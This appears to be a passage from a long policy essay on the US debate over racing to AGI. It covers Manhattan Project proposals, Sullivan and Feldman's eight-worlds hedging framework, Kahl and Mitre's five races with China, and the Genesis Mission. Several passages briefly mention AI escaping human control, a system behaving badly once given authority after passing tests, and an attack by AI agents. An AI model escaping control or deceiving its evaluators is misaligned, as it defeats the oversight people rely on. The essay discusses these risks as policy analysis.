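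But an estimate near zero is hard to defend, because it requires great confidence in the theory behind it. Lindsay argues that AI narratives misunderstand what intelligence is. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's 1979 remark that "computers don't give a damn", and he thinks language models still cannot make real moral or institutional commitments. Suppose he allowed a one-in-twenty chance that this theory is wrong, and a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2041 if it is. His estimate would then be at least 1 per cent (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01), and the project would again be worth up to $30 billion. A single system that met his definition would also prove him wrong, but most of Horowitz and Kahn's advice would still be useful.

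Lindsay's estimate is somewhat easier to defend because he defines AGI strictly, as one system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in *all* areas. He readily accepts that machines will beat people at many particular tasks. The commentators who said in December 2025 that AGI had been achieved were using a much lower threshold, so they and Lindsay could both have been right. The strict definition also makes his estimate less relevant to policy, because an AI system that doesn't care about anything might still automate AI research, which is the step Aschenbrenner's argument depends on.

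### Schmidt and Xu

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had more influence in Washington than most critics of the race. He had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and for years had been one of the best-known people warning about Chinese competition. In August 2025 he and Selina Xu, a technology analyst, argued in the New York Times that the United States had become too fixated on AGI. They called its timing uncertain and wrote that science had "yet to find a clear path" to intelligence beyond the human level. They feared that Silicon Valley was missing chances to use existing AI while China was taking them.

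They also worried that the fixation was alienating the public. Horowitz and Kahn say little about this, but it matters for adoption because people who hear mostly that AI is meant to surpass them may be less willing to have it in their schools and hospitals.

In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell compared the essay with one that Schmidt had published in the Wall Street Journal a few months earlier. In that earlier piece, Schmidt expected AI systems to become as capable as the world's top scientists, probably by the end of the decade. Farrell concluded that Schmidt was coming to see AGI as a bad bet. Either that reading went too far or Schmidt changed his mind again, because *How the U.S. Can Lead* (Schmidt, 2025), published in Time that December, called the stakes of AGI "immense" and said it could shift the global balance of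 power. Schmidt now described several overlapping contests, much as Kahl and Mitre do in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

### Whether the country has to choose

A country might compete in several AI contests at once, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in response to Schmidt and to Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had made a similar argument. Its researchers agreed that American companies focused too narrowly on large language models. But they found that China was spreading AI through its economy while also pursuing AGI, and that its scientists saw no contradiction between the two. Several leading Chinese researchers think the most likely route to an early form of AGI is embodied AI, meaning systems that act in the physical world and learn from it. On that view, putting robots in factories is both adoption and AGI research.

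Adoption and frontier development are connected in the United States as well. The Pentagon's January strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, which it can do only if laboratories keep releasing them. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models that staff across the department are to use. Customers who pay to use today's models in turn help fund the next ones.

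Horowitz and Kahn concede much of this. Near the end of their essay they write that some of the best policies for AI leadership today "will also hasten the arrival of more advanced systems". Their examples are the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put large sums into American technology, and investment in the power supply. They ask only that the pursuit of AGI not come at the expense of adoption. Their disagreement is about priorities, and it is much milder than the word "delusion" in their title suggests.

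A bolder reply is that frontier research may be the fastest route to adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the disagreement over this claim the "diffusion crux". People took decades to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might learn an organisation's habits on the job and fix the problems holding up its own deployment. Past rates of adoption would then be a poor guide to the future. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and will become capable enough that today's arguments about its limits no longer apply.

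Better models would remove some obstacles. An AI agent that can read badly organised records needs less preparation, and one that follows plain instructions needs less training for its users. But better models would not remove the need for regulatory approval, settle who is legally liable for mistakes or win the consent of a public that wants AI development to pause. The Pentagon needed a board of officials to waive its own requirements, and a more intelligent model would have needed the same waivers. So the bolder reply probably holds for some uses, such as writing software, much sooner than for medicine or military command.

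Where money, equipment or staff are scarce, adopting existing AI still competes with preparing for superintelligence. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, accepts that AGI or superintelligence is coming but expects it to arrive unevenly. He wants "vastly more effort" on absorbing the AI that already exists. Teddy Collins, another participant in the conversation, points out that the Pentagon has limited bureaucratic capacity. The same officials may be needed both to prepare for a transformative system and to get ordinary automation working.

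The conflict is clearest in the commission's request for a DX rating, which could make a factory that needs a bigger power connection for its robots wait behind the data centres. Someone who accepts Horowitz and Kahn's argument could oppose the rating and still support building more power plants, which would help both the laboratory and the factory.

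## The case for planning across several possible futures

Horowitz and Kahn doubt that superintelligence is close, and Lindsay all but rules it out. Other critics of the race avoid basing policy on a single forecast. The best known of them, Jake Sullivan and Colin Kahl, who held senior posts in the Biden administration, want a policy that would still work if their best guess about AI proved wrong.

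Sullivan, the national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, said in mid-2025 on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution that transformative AI might arrive within a couple of years and that officials had to make decisions with that in mind. But he did not think it was certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very able people disagreed about how much still had to happen first. In office he had met the leaders of all the frontier laboratories, as well as investors, academics, and technologists who were sceptical of AI. He also read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which an intelligence explosion begins within a few years, and called people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists found it totally credible and others had doubts. Sullivan did not say how much the sceptics changed policy.

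Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, now directs an international studies institute at Stanford. In a January 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, he cited a growing number of experts who thought AGI might soon make scientific discoveries and tackle hard security problems. He compared such systems to millions of brilliant minds working at machine speed.

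Jim Mitre of RAND made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee that March. He asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers at the touch of a button. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) called on the Pentagon to test its next defence strategy against several dangers. AGI might produce a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to hit back in kind. It might also change the balance of power more gradually, in favour of whoever adopted it best. Amateurs might use it to make weapons, it might escape human control, and the race to build it might cause a war. Under a strategy designed only for the decisive weapon, the Pentagon would put all its effort into getting AGI first, which would be a mistake if adopting it well mattered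 more.

### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026) turned this way of thinking into a method in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs article published in January. Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, had previously built AI systems for the government. Sullivan and Feldman argue that most confident advice about AI rests on hidden assumptions. People who want to invest heavily in frontier models assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy, while those who mainly want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

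They therefore ask three questions:

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for a long time at "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which might be superb at coding but poor at judgment?
- Can rivals easily copy a breakthrough, for instance by stealing the weights or by distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and planning to copy American advances later?

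With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Suggested American policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as possible, protect the laboratories, seek restraint with China |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead without an emergency programme, slow down where safety requires it, reassure other countries |
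| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, strengthen cyber and biological defences, cooperate to keep the technology from terrorists and rogue states |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences; invest in robotics and spread safe systems abroad |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily, build up robotics and manufacturing, push adoption and exports, keep chip controls |
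| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use the lead for medicine, education and weak industries; make sure exported systems are safe |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Finance American AI abroad, release or license safe models widely, rely less on export controls |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Let expected sales guide investment; make American and allied systems the world's default |

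Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the real answers may lie in between, and that catching up, for example, might be only somewhat hard. They also want people to use the table to find out what they actually disagree about, and it works quite well for the arguments so far. Horowitz and Kahn mostly have the bounded worlds in mind. Aschenbrenner is harder to place, because his fear that Chinese spies will steal the weights belongs to World Three, while his government project is partly an attempt to make copying hard and so move the country to World One.

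### What helps in both World One and World Seven

China races in both of these worlds, so the differences in policy come from the technology.

In World One, an American laboratory is close to building an AI system that can improve itself, and a rival without the same chips and expertise would need years to match it. Sullivan and Feldman think the US government might then have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0", with public money, military-style secrecy and perhaps wider use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over industry. Officials would have to choose between one organisation, which would be easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might succeed sooner. They would also tighten export controls at every stage of chip production.

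They might also seek an agreement with Beijing to limit development until safety work caught up. Sullivan and Feldman expect such a deal to be fragile, because it would be hard to verify and either side might gain by breaking it. Still, by September 2026, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

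In World Seven, a Chinese laboratory can reproduce an American model within weeks. A Manhattan Project would then pay for research that China could copy cheaply, and secrecy would achieve little. Sullivan and Feldman would work harder to get American systems adopted abroad. The Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests overseas, could help fund data centres and networks, and companies might let anyone download safe versions of important models. The United States would still have to innovate at least as fast as China to protect its computer networks and armed forces.

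A new power station would be useful in World One, where it could supply a huge training run, and in World Seven, where it could supply factories full of robots or data centres with foreign customers. Sullivan and Feldman expect most futures to require energy, computing power, basic research, skilled people, advanced manufacturing and reliable allies. Risk management also matters in both worlds, although the main fear in World One is losing control of a superintelligence, while in bounded worlds such as World Seven it is people misusing AI.

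Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, could win a large market in World Seven but would give away the decisive technology in World One, and nobody could take the weights back. Chip sales are easier to reverse because the US government can stop future shipments, though it cannot recall the chips China has already bought.

The value of chip controls also depends on why copying is easy. Sullivan and Feldman consider the controls essentially useless if China can make good enough chips itself, but the controls can still buy time if China relies on theft or distillation.

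### Five races at once

Kahl and Mitre also want Washington to prepare for more than one kind of contest, but they start from the existing competition. They argued in *The Real AI Race* and its summary, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose to China elsewhere. Kahl added figures in November 2025 in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

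In the race to innovate, winning means having the best models and the most computing power to train and run them. Kahl thought the United States was ahead on both. He estimated that the best Chinese models were about six months behind, down from one or two years not long before. He also estimated that about 75 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing was in the United States or run by American companies, compared with about 15 per cent for China.

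The race to bring AI into national security is a contest to turn models into better intelligence, faster decisions and useful autonomous weapons. Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage here because its government requires civilian companies to work with the armed forces. American agencies lacked early access to the newest models and were slow to buy them.

Winning the race for economic integration would mean using AI to raise productivity across the economy while managing the job losses. Kahl was most worried about factories. China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 35,000. He also expected automation to be less contentious in China, where the population is ageing and shrinking, than in the United States, where it could cause a political backlash.

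The United States and China are also racing to supply the chips, data centres, models and technical standards that other countries use. The winner gains customers, influence and more say over how much surveillance and censorship those systems allow. American companies do well in rich or populous countries, but Kahl expects them to neglect many poor ones. China can offer those countries cheaper systems that are good enough, along with the roads and electricity needed to run a data centre.

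Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid the race to the bottom. If each side cuts corners on safety to keep up with the other, both face a greater risk of a terrorist attack, an accidental war or an AI that nobody controls. Kahl and Mitre recommend crisis exercises at home and limited cooperation with China, perhaps starting with sharing information about AI incidents.

In his next article, *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), Kahl was less hopeful about America winning than he had been a year earlier, when he was writing about how it could keep its primacy. He argued that the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" (reproduced by QOSHE, 2026). American companies would lead in the most advanced models and services, while Chinese companies would gain ground in cheaper exports and in machines and factories. He thought this had become more likely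 in December 2025, when President Trump decided to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip.

Aschenbrenner could reply that whoever won the race to innovate might soon win most of the others, because a superintelligence could also design better robots and cheaper systems for export. Kahl and Mitre give the other races so much weight partly because they expect frontier models to become more accessible, so that being first may not be decisive. This assumption about how easy it is to catch up may well be right, but it would be wrong in World One. Sullivan and Feldman want people to state such assumptions openly.

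### What hedging costs

Sullivan and Feldman would have officials first test each policy against a base case, the world the officials think most likely. Officials would then look for ways to prevent the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds seem unlikely. Finally, they would hedge by favouring policies that work in several worlds or are easy to reverse.

However, the base case may not be very likely. Suppose an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 30 per cent, the chance that catching up is hard at 40 per cent and the chance that China is racing at 60 per cent. If these are independent, World Seven is the most likely of the eight, but at only about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). World One is at about 7 per cent (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6). In practice the three are not independent, because Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if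 the United States reaches superintelligence. That makes World One more likely than this calculation suggests and World Two less stable.

Preparing for eight possible worlds costs much more than writing eight plans. Suppose Washington has $200 billion, but would need $150 billion to stay ahead in World One and another $150 billion to win enough foreign customers in World Seven. Splitting the money equally would fail in both. Hedging works badly when a country gets almost nothing for coming close, which is how supporters of racing see AGI. It works much better when each extra dollar brings some benefit, as with power stations or staff training. Sullivan and Feldman do not estimate what their hedge would cost.

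Measures that reduce one of the dangers Mitre described to the Senate could also make another worse, according to NSI's 2025 summary of his views. A secret national project, for example, might keep weapons knowledge away from amateurs but alarm Beijing. Sullivan and Feldman suggest going back to the probabilities and asking which mistake would do more damage. This is sensible, but two officials who assign different probabilities would still disagree about the project.

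Planning for every future can also become a way to avoid choosing. Roger Martin, who writes about business strategy, argued in *The big lie of strategic planning* (Martin, 2014) that executives find real strategy frightening because it means giving up some options. Sullivan and Feldman never say which world is their base case. They say that if the American government reached superintelligence first in World One, it would have to decide whether to stop others from getting it, but they don't say what it should decide.

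Sullivan takes more definite positions in *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026), published a few months later. He describes a contest with no end date, and calls for much more federal research funding, a stronger industrial base, faster military innovation and strict controls on advanced chips. This programme fits World Five best, where AI is bounded and catching up is hard. It fits World One poorly, because a contest there might well end with one side permanently ahead. But he still wants the United States to lead in invention, production and control of vital supplies "all at once", and does not say which should take priority when money runs short.

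He also denies that safety slows a country down, arguing that governments and companies adopt a technology faster when they trust it. That is plausible for a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system, but less convincing for a laboratory deciding whether to delay a training run while a rival carries on. In October 2026, The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reported that he put the American lead at about six months and still warned against staying ahead at the expense of safety.

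Christopher Chivvis, the host of the Carnegie podcast, pressed Kahl on the same problem. Chivvis said that falling behind China would mostly be bad but not catastrophic, whereas careless development might be catastrophic, and asked whether that was a reason to slow down. Kahl replied that slowing down also risked catastrophe, above all a war over Taiwan that better American military technology might deter. He considered the race "baked in" to both geopolitics and business, and thought only a serious incident was likely to make anyone slow down. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown partly supports his view, since it followed the attack by OpenAI's agents.

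Sullivan was most openly noncommittal about whether the United States should seek lasting strategic dominance. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, suggested that the United States and China might both have to renounce it, because otherwise each would expect the other to seek it. Sullivan admitted that his answer would sound "a little evasive". He thought it was too early for declarations, and preferred to keep the American lead, make sure no rival could put the country at its mercy, and keep talking to Beijing. This ambiguity leaves room for a later agreement, but meanwhile Chinese planners have to guess what Washington intends, and they may assume the worst.

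All this assumes that officials will know when to change course. Sullivan and Feldman want the intelligence agencies to track the pace of AI progress, the speed of copying and the direction of Chinese investment, and to update the odds of each future. The evidence may be mixed. Kahl measured China's lag in months for models and in years for chips, so catching up looks easy in models but hard in chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and published its weights. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire said it was probably China's most capable model, and that Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American ones. This is evidence that models are easy to match, but it doesn't show that chips are.

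Mitre and Predd warn in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that the threshold for AGI may be unknowable. In *Why Bother Doing Strategy*, Martin asks how people who put off decisions until the world is more certain will know when that day has come. The problem is worst if takeoff is fast, because a secure project begun only after clear signs of World One would probably be finished too late. To hedge against World One, a government would have to pay for some of the most expensive preparations while that world still looked unlikely.

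## Why critics reject the Manhattan Project as a model

Sullivan and Feldman think a new Manhattan Project might make sense if superintelligence were close and hard to copy. Even then, officials would have to decide how much of the original to imitate. The wartime project had a known physical principle, one product it could test, one customer, strict secrecy, and a weapon that a country either had or lacked. AI differs from the bomb on each of these points, though not every difference supports the critics' case. Some critics also complain that the people who proposed the new project in 2024 barely described it.

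### What the commission left out

AI policy writer Dean Ball read the commission's report the week it came out and concluded, in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, that the short recommendation was the fullest account of the plan in nearly 800 pages. One chapter covers competition with China over AI and other new technologies, but as far as he could tell it never mentions AGI or a Manhattan Project. The recommendation seemed to him to have been inserted, and he guessed it was a trial balloon.

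Ball took the plan's DX rating to mean that the government would have first claim on every AI chip Nvidia sells, on the chips already in American data centres and even on the companies' models. The government could not seize anything, but he thought this priority came close to control over whatever the economy needs to build AGI, and that the plan might cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Ball then noted that the commission had not discussed who would lead the project, whether the top companies would merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, or whether their many foreign employees could take part. It also had not considered whether the armed forces would release AGI to the public or keep it for the government and its partners. The US government was also trying to break up Google, which owned more computing power than anyone else and would presumably have been needed for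 such a project.

The recommendation for a Manhattan Project for AI leaves open some questions that determine whether the project is worth having. If it barred foreign staff, it would lose many of the best researchers, and if it let them in, it would be harder to keep secret. A recommendation can leave more open than a bill can, and Congress could have held hearings on these questions.

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence that China was racing to build AGI, as Helberg had told Reuters, and found none. In its 793 pages and 344 endnotes, he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations. He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviets had four, while the Americans had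 dozens. Lovely also found basic mistakes in the report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a model rather than a company.

The mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the draft, but they don't show that the recommendation was wrong. The missing evidence is a more serious problem. Helberg may have known things the report left out, but the commission was asking for a wartime effort against a rival whose intentions it had not documented.

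### The bomb and AGI compared

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. By 1942 they understood it well enough to divide the remaining work into engineering problems such as uranium enrichment and metallurgy. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call this a growth in the problem's "surface area", meaning the number of parts that people can work on at the same time. The larger the surface area, the more progress money can buy. They argue that even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its national output on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on.

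In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that AGI had most likely not reached the stage at which a crash programme could work, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. AI now attracts far more money, which is a sign that a crash programme could work but also weakens the case for a state project. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American output a year, a share that would be roughly $100 billion today. The $3 trillion that Morgan Stanley expected American data centres to cost by 2029 would pay for 30 years at that rate. If money can speed progress towards AGI, investors are already providing it. A government project would have to add something they cannot supply, such as protection from foreign spies or faster permission to build power lines.

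The nearest thing AI has to a known principle is a scaling law. As Ball explains, a model's "cross-entropy loss" falls as developers increase its size, data and computing power. This loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and each further reduction takes more of these resources than the last. The law predicts the loss quite well, but not which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Nobody can calculate how much computing power AGI needs in the way physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed.

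Ball doubted in 2024 that a lower loss would by itself produce "genius insights", and expected the next big models to disappoint. AI's record in mathematics since then makes him look too pessimistic about the field. But some of that progress came from letting models compute for longer before they answer, an alternative he discussed at the time. He pointed out that this requires data centres near large populations, while training sites can go almost anywhere. A project that had committed in 2024 to a few giant training sites might therefore have built the wrong facilities. Supporting several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium and plutonium, would be safer.

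The wartime scientists could also tell that they had succeeded when their test device exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. No single test could show that an AGI project had succeeded, partly because AGI has no agreed definition and partly because a system might pass every test of ability and still behave badly once given real authority. The project would need a series of milestones with separate tests of ability and safety, and its leaders would have to decide in advance which results would make them stop.

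The government was the wartime project's only customer, and it owned the results. In *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, South China Morning Post commentator Zhang Zhipeng (2025) notes that the government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents, although contractors such as DuPont did some of the work. AI companies, by contrast, raise their own money and sell to almost anyone. Tooze (2026) argues in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* that this difference is why AI does not repeat the 1940s, and he cites a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market.

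Private financial interests matter most if an AGI project has to slow down. Roosevelt could have closed Los Alamos without hurting any shareholders, but a government that halted frontier AI today would face investors, lenders and customers who stood to lose money. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would leave most of these interests in place. Nationalising the companies would give officials more control, but they would also have to run a very large consumer business.

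Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that secrecy did not keep Soviet spies out even at Los Alamos, so key ideas about AI would probably leak too and rivals would stay close behind. She also cites research suggesting that secrecy makes an organisation worse at deliberating and damages the trust that international cooperation needs. AI researchers also started from a much more open culture than wartime physicists, and the methods behind current models have been spreading around the world since 2017.

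However, theft of the finished product would be worse with AI than with the bomb. Soviet scientists had a stolen bomb design but still had to produce the plutonium, and they did not test a weapon until 1949. A thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. A secure project should therefore put more effort into guarding the weights than into hiding general ideas. Controlling chips would also help. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes the need for finite physical inputs as a real similarity between a nuclear explosion and a large language model.

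### One weapon or many small advantages

Critics argue that the value of AI is continuous, because each improvement brings some benefit and a country with a slightly weaker model still gets most of what the leader gets. The value of a first nuclear weapon, by contrast, is close to binary. In August 1945 the United States was the only country that could destroy a city with a single aircraft, and a rival with a nearly finished bomb was hardly better off than one with no bomb.

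Ball asks whether AGI would be more like electricity or computers than like a bomb. Every modern army needs both, but nobody thinks of its most fearsome weapons as essentially electrical. Electricity and computers run the factories that make the weapons, the logistics that deliver them and the communications that help commanders use them. He doubts that a Manhattan Project for electricity would have been wise.

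Suppose two countries' AI improves by ten points a year on some scale, with the follower one year behind. When the leader reaches 100, the follower is at 90. If military value is proportional to the score, the leader has an advantage of about 11 per cent (100 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.11), which is useful but not overwhelming. If AI has no military value below 100 and full value at 100, only the leader gets any military value from AI for the next year.

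If the value is continuous, the leader would lose part of a modest advantage by spending three months on extra safety tests, and spreading money across many uses would make sense. If the value is binary, the leader could lose the whole contest through the same delay, which favours a single crash programme.

The contrast between the atomic bomb as a sudden breakthrough and AI as gradual progress is less clear than it sounds. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years but did not come to dominate the Soviet Union, partly because it had few of them at first. Smooth progress in AI could also have sudden effects, since a slight improvement may let a cyberweapon get through defences that would otherwise have stopped it completely. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump, because very rapid progress would also turn a six-month lead into a huge gap.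 The comparison with electricity is persuasive for most of what armies do, such as maintenance and planning, but much weaker for AI that improves AI, because electricity had no similar ability to improve itself.

### Who would control the system

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks that people building AGI would have to ask whether it would pursue aims of its own. The scientists at Los Alamos never had to ask this about the bomb. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called the proposed race "a suicide race". Like Aschenbrenner, he expected AGI to improve itself very quickly. He thought that nobody knew how to control such a system and that people in a race would have no chance to learn. He accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable, and like Lovely he thought its technical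 confusions showed a lack of expert advice.

Tegmark overstates the agreement among experts. Amodei signed the same 2023 warning about extinction that Tegmark cites, yet he thinks extra safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Tegmark's objection doesn't depend on certainty, though, because even a one-in-five chance of losing control would make reaching AGI first much less attractive, and the commission had no plan for keeping control.

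Tegmark would rather have the United States build "Tool AI" for industry, science, education, healthcare and defence. This is harder because AI companies now sell one general model for writing software, analysing experiments and answering patients' questions. Someone would have to decide when a very capable tool becomes the AGI he wants to avoid.

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist, is more concerned with the people who make the decisions. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, September 2026) examines the Manhattan framing and what the nuclear comparison implies for command and control and for safety. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that might later help people build biological weapons or attack power grids. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful because it draws attention to the danger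 of giving one person so much responsibility. However, a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it, whereas a nuclear launch could kill multitudes in half an hour.

Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with threats from advanced AI. Her comparison also raises a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants to take control of superintelligence away from chief executives. A national project might only transfer that control to a president who already has sole authority over nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to authorize their use. An AGI project could adopt a similar rule from the start, for example by requiring several officials to approve any military use or public release.

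### Apollo instead of Manhattan

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, accept that AGI is vital to American security and that a very large national programme may be the right response. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they propose the Apollo programme as the model. Apollo used about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project, but civilians ran it in public, and its advances in guidance and propulsion had both military and civilian uses.

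Their programme would begin by spreading AI through society. The government would pay for education in AI and set up local offices to help small businesses adopt it, much as agricultural extension offices have helped farmers. It would also fund practical applications in schools, healthcare, public administration and cyber defence. Finally, it would fund research on technical approaches that companies neglect, in case China finds a better route to AGI, and on safety and protecting models from theft.

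The government would also build a national collection of data, including records of how experts solve difficult problems and data from machines that act in the physical world. It would expand the energy supply, especially nuclear power, and conduct careful diplomacy with China to keep the programme from starting a militarised race.

Chessen and Martell worry that a secret military project would destroy public trust. They point to nuclear power, which they say caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but which the public never stopped associating with the bomb. They also fear that a contest of huge construction projects would suit China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding power generation five times as fast as the United States. Ball cites an analyst who thought China could build a giant data centre in six months. The main reason to doubt that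 China would win is the large American lead in computing power that Kahl described.

Apollo is an awkward model for Chessen and Martell's seven-part programme. Apollo had one easily tested goal, to land a man on the Moon and bring him home, and one main customer, NASA. It was also a race against the Soviet Union. Chessen and Martell's programme has no comparable goal for deciding which part comes first, and they propose no budget for any part. Most of the parts would be useful anyway, as would most of Horowitz and Kahn's advice. But the comparison with Apollo does not help in choosing between a power station, a safety laboratory and an office for small businesses when there is money for only one.

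### What the nuclear comparison can still teach

Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many of the lessons did not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. Nuclear history has supplied concepts such as deterrence, which researchers have adapted to rivalry over AI. It has also made ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious officials proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s.

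In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed an international body with a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. One work in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance, and that similar plans for AI would look just as unfair to a rival. The same objection could apply to Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a share of the benefits once the United States has superintelligence.

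Hatz included only works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it isn't surprising that they contain some. Still, she makes a good case that the differences between AI and the bomb are a reason to be careful about copying the Manhattan Project's organisation, but not to ignore the history.

Supporters can also defend the "Manhattan Project" label because it conveys that the matter is urgent, that the work needs protection from spies, and that a government should answer for a technology this dangerous. Someone could accept all of that and still prefer several competing laboratories under strict security rules. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds some of the reasons that scientists gave for building the bomb "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today. He concludes that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible. That is a reason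 to take the technology seriously, but it doesn't settle who should build it. A foreign rival who takes the label literally may also see a reason for sabotage.

### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration has repeatedly invoked the Manhattan Project when discussing AI. In February 2025, as Gibbons recounts, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". Officials also compared its scale to that of the Apollo program, according to McKenzie (2025) in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*.

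The order puts the energy secretary in charge of carrying out the mission and gives the president's science adviser overall leadership. The Energy Department must build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and laboratories where AI can direct experiments. Agencies are to use it on at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The order does not mention AGI, and it includes neither the multiyear contracts nor the DX rating that the commission wanted.

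An executive order directs agencies under existing law, and a later president can revoke it. It also cannot supply money that Congress has not approved. Zhang Zhipeng counted six places where the order makes its plans "subject to available appropriations", and called the order an unfunded mandate. In his view, Washington owned the research in the 1940s but now uses technology that belongs to private companies.

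A year later the mission had grown but was still short of money. Around 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Companies had promised another $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to their models. The contributors included Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

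Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap 2027 funding for work related to the Genesis Mission at about $468 million. In late November, the department was running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said funding was limiting its impact. He has also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission, according to Clare Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

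Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, their spending as a share of the economy would be about a twentieth of the Manhattan Project's at its peak. The Senate's figure would be less than half of 1 per cent.

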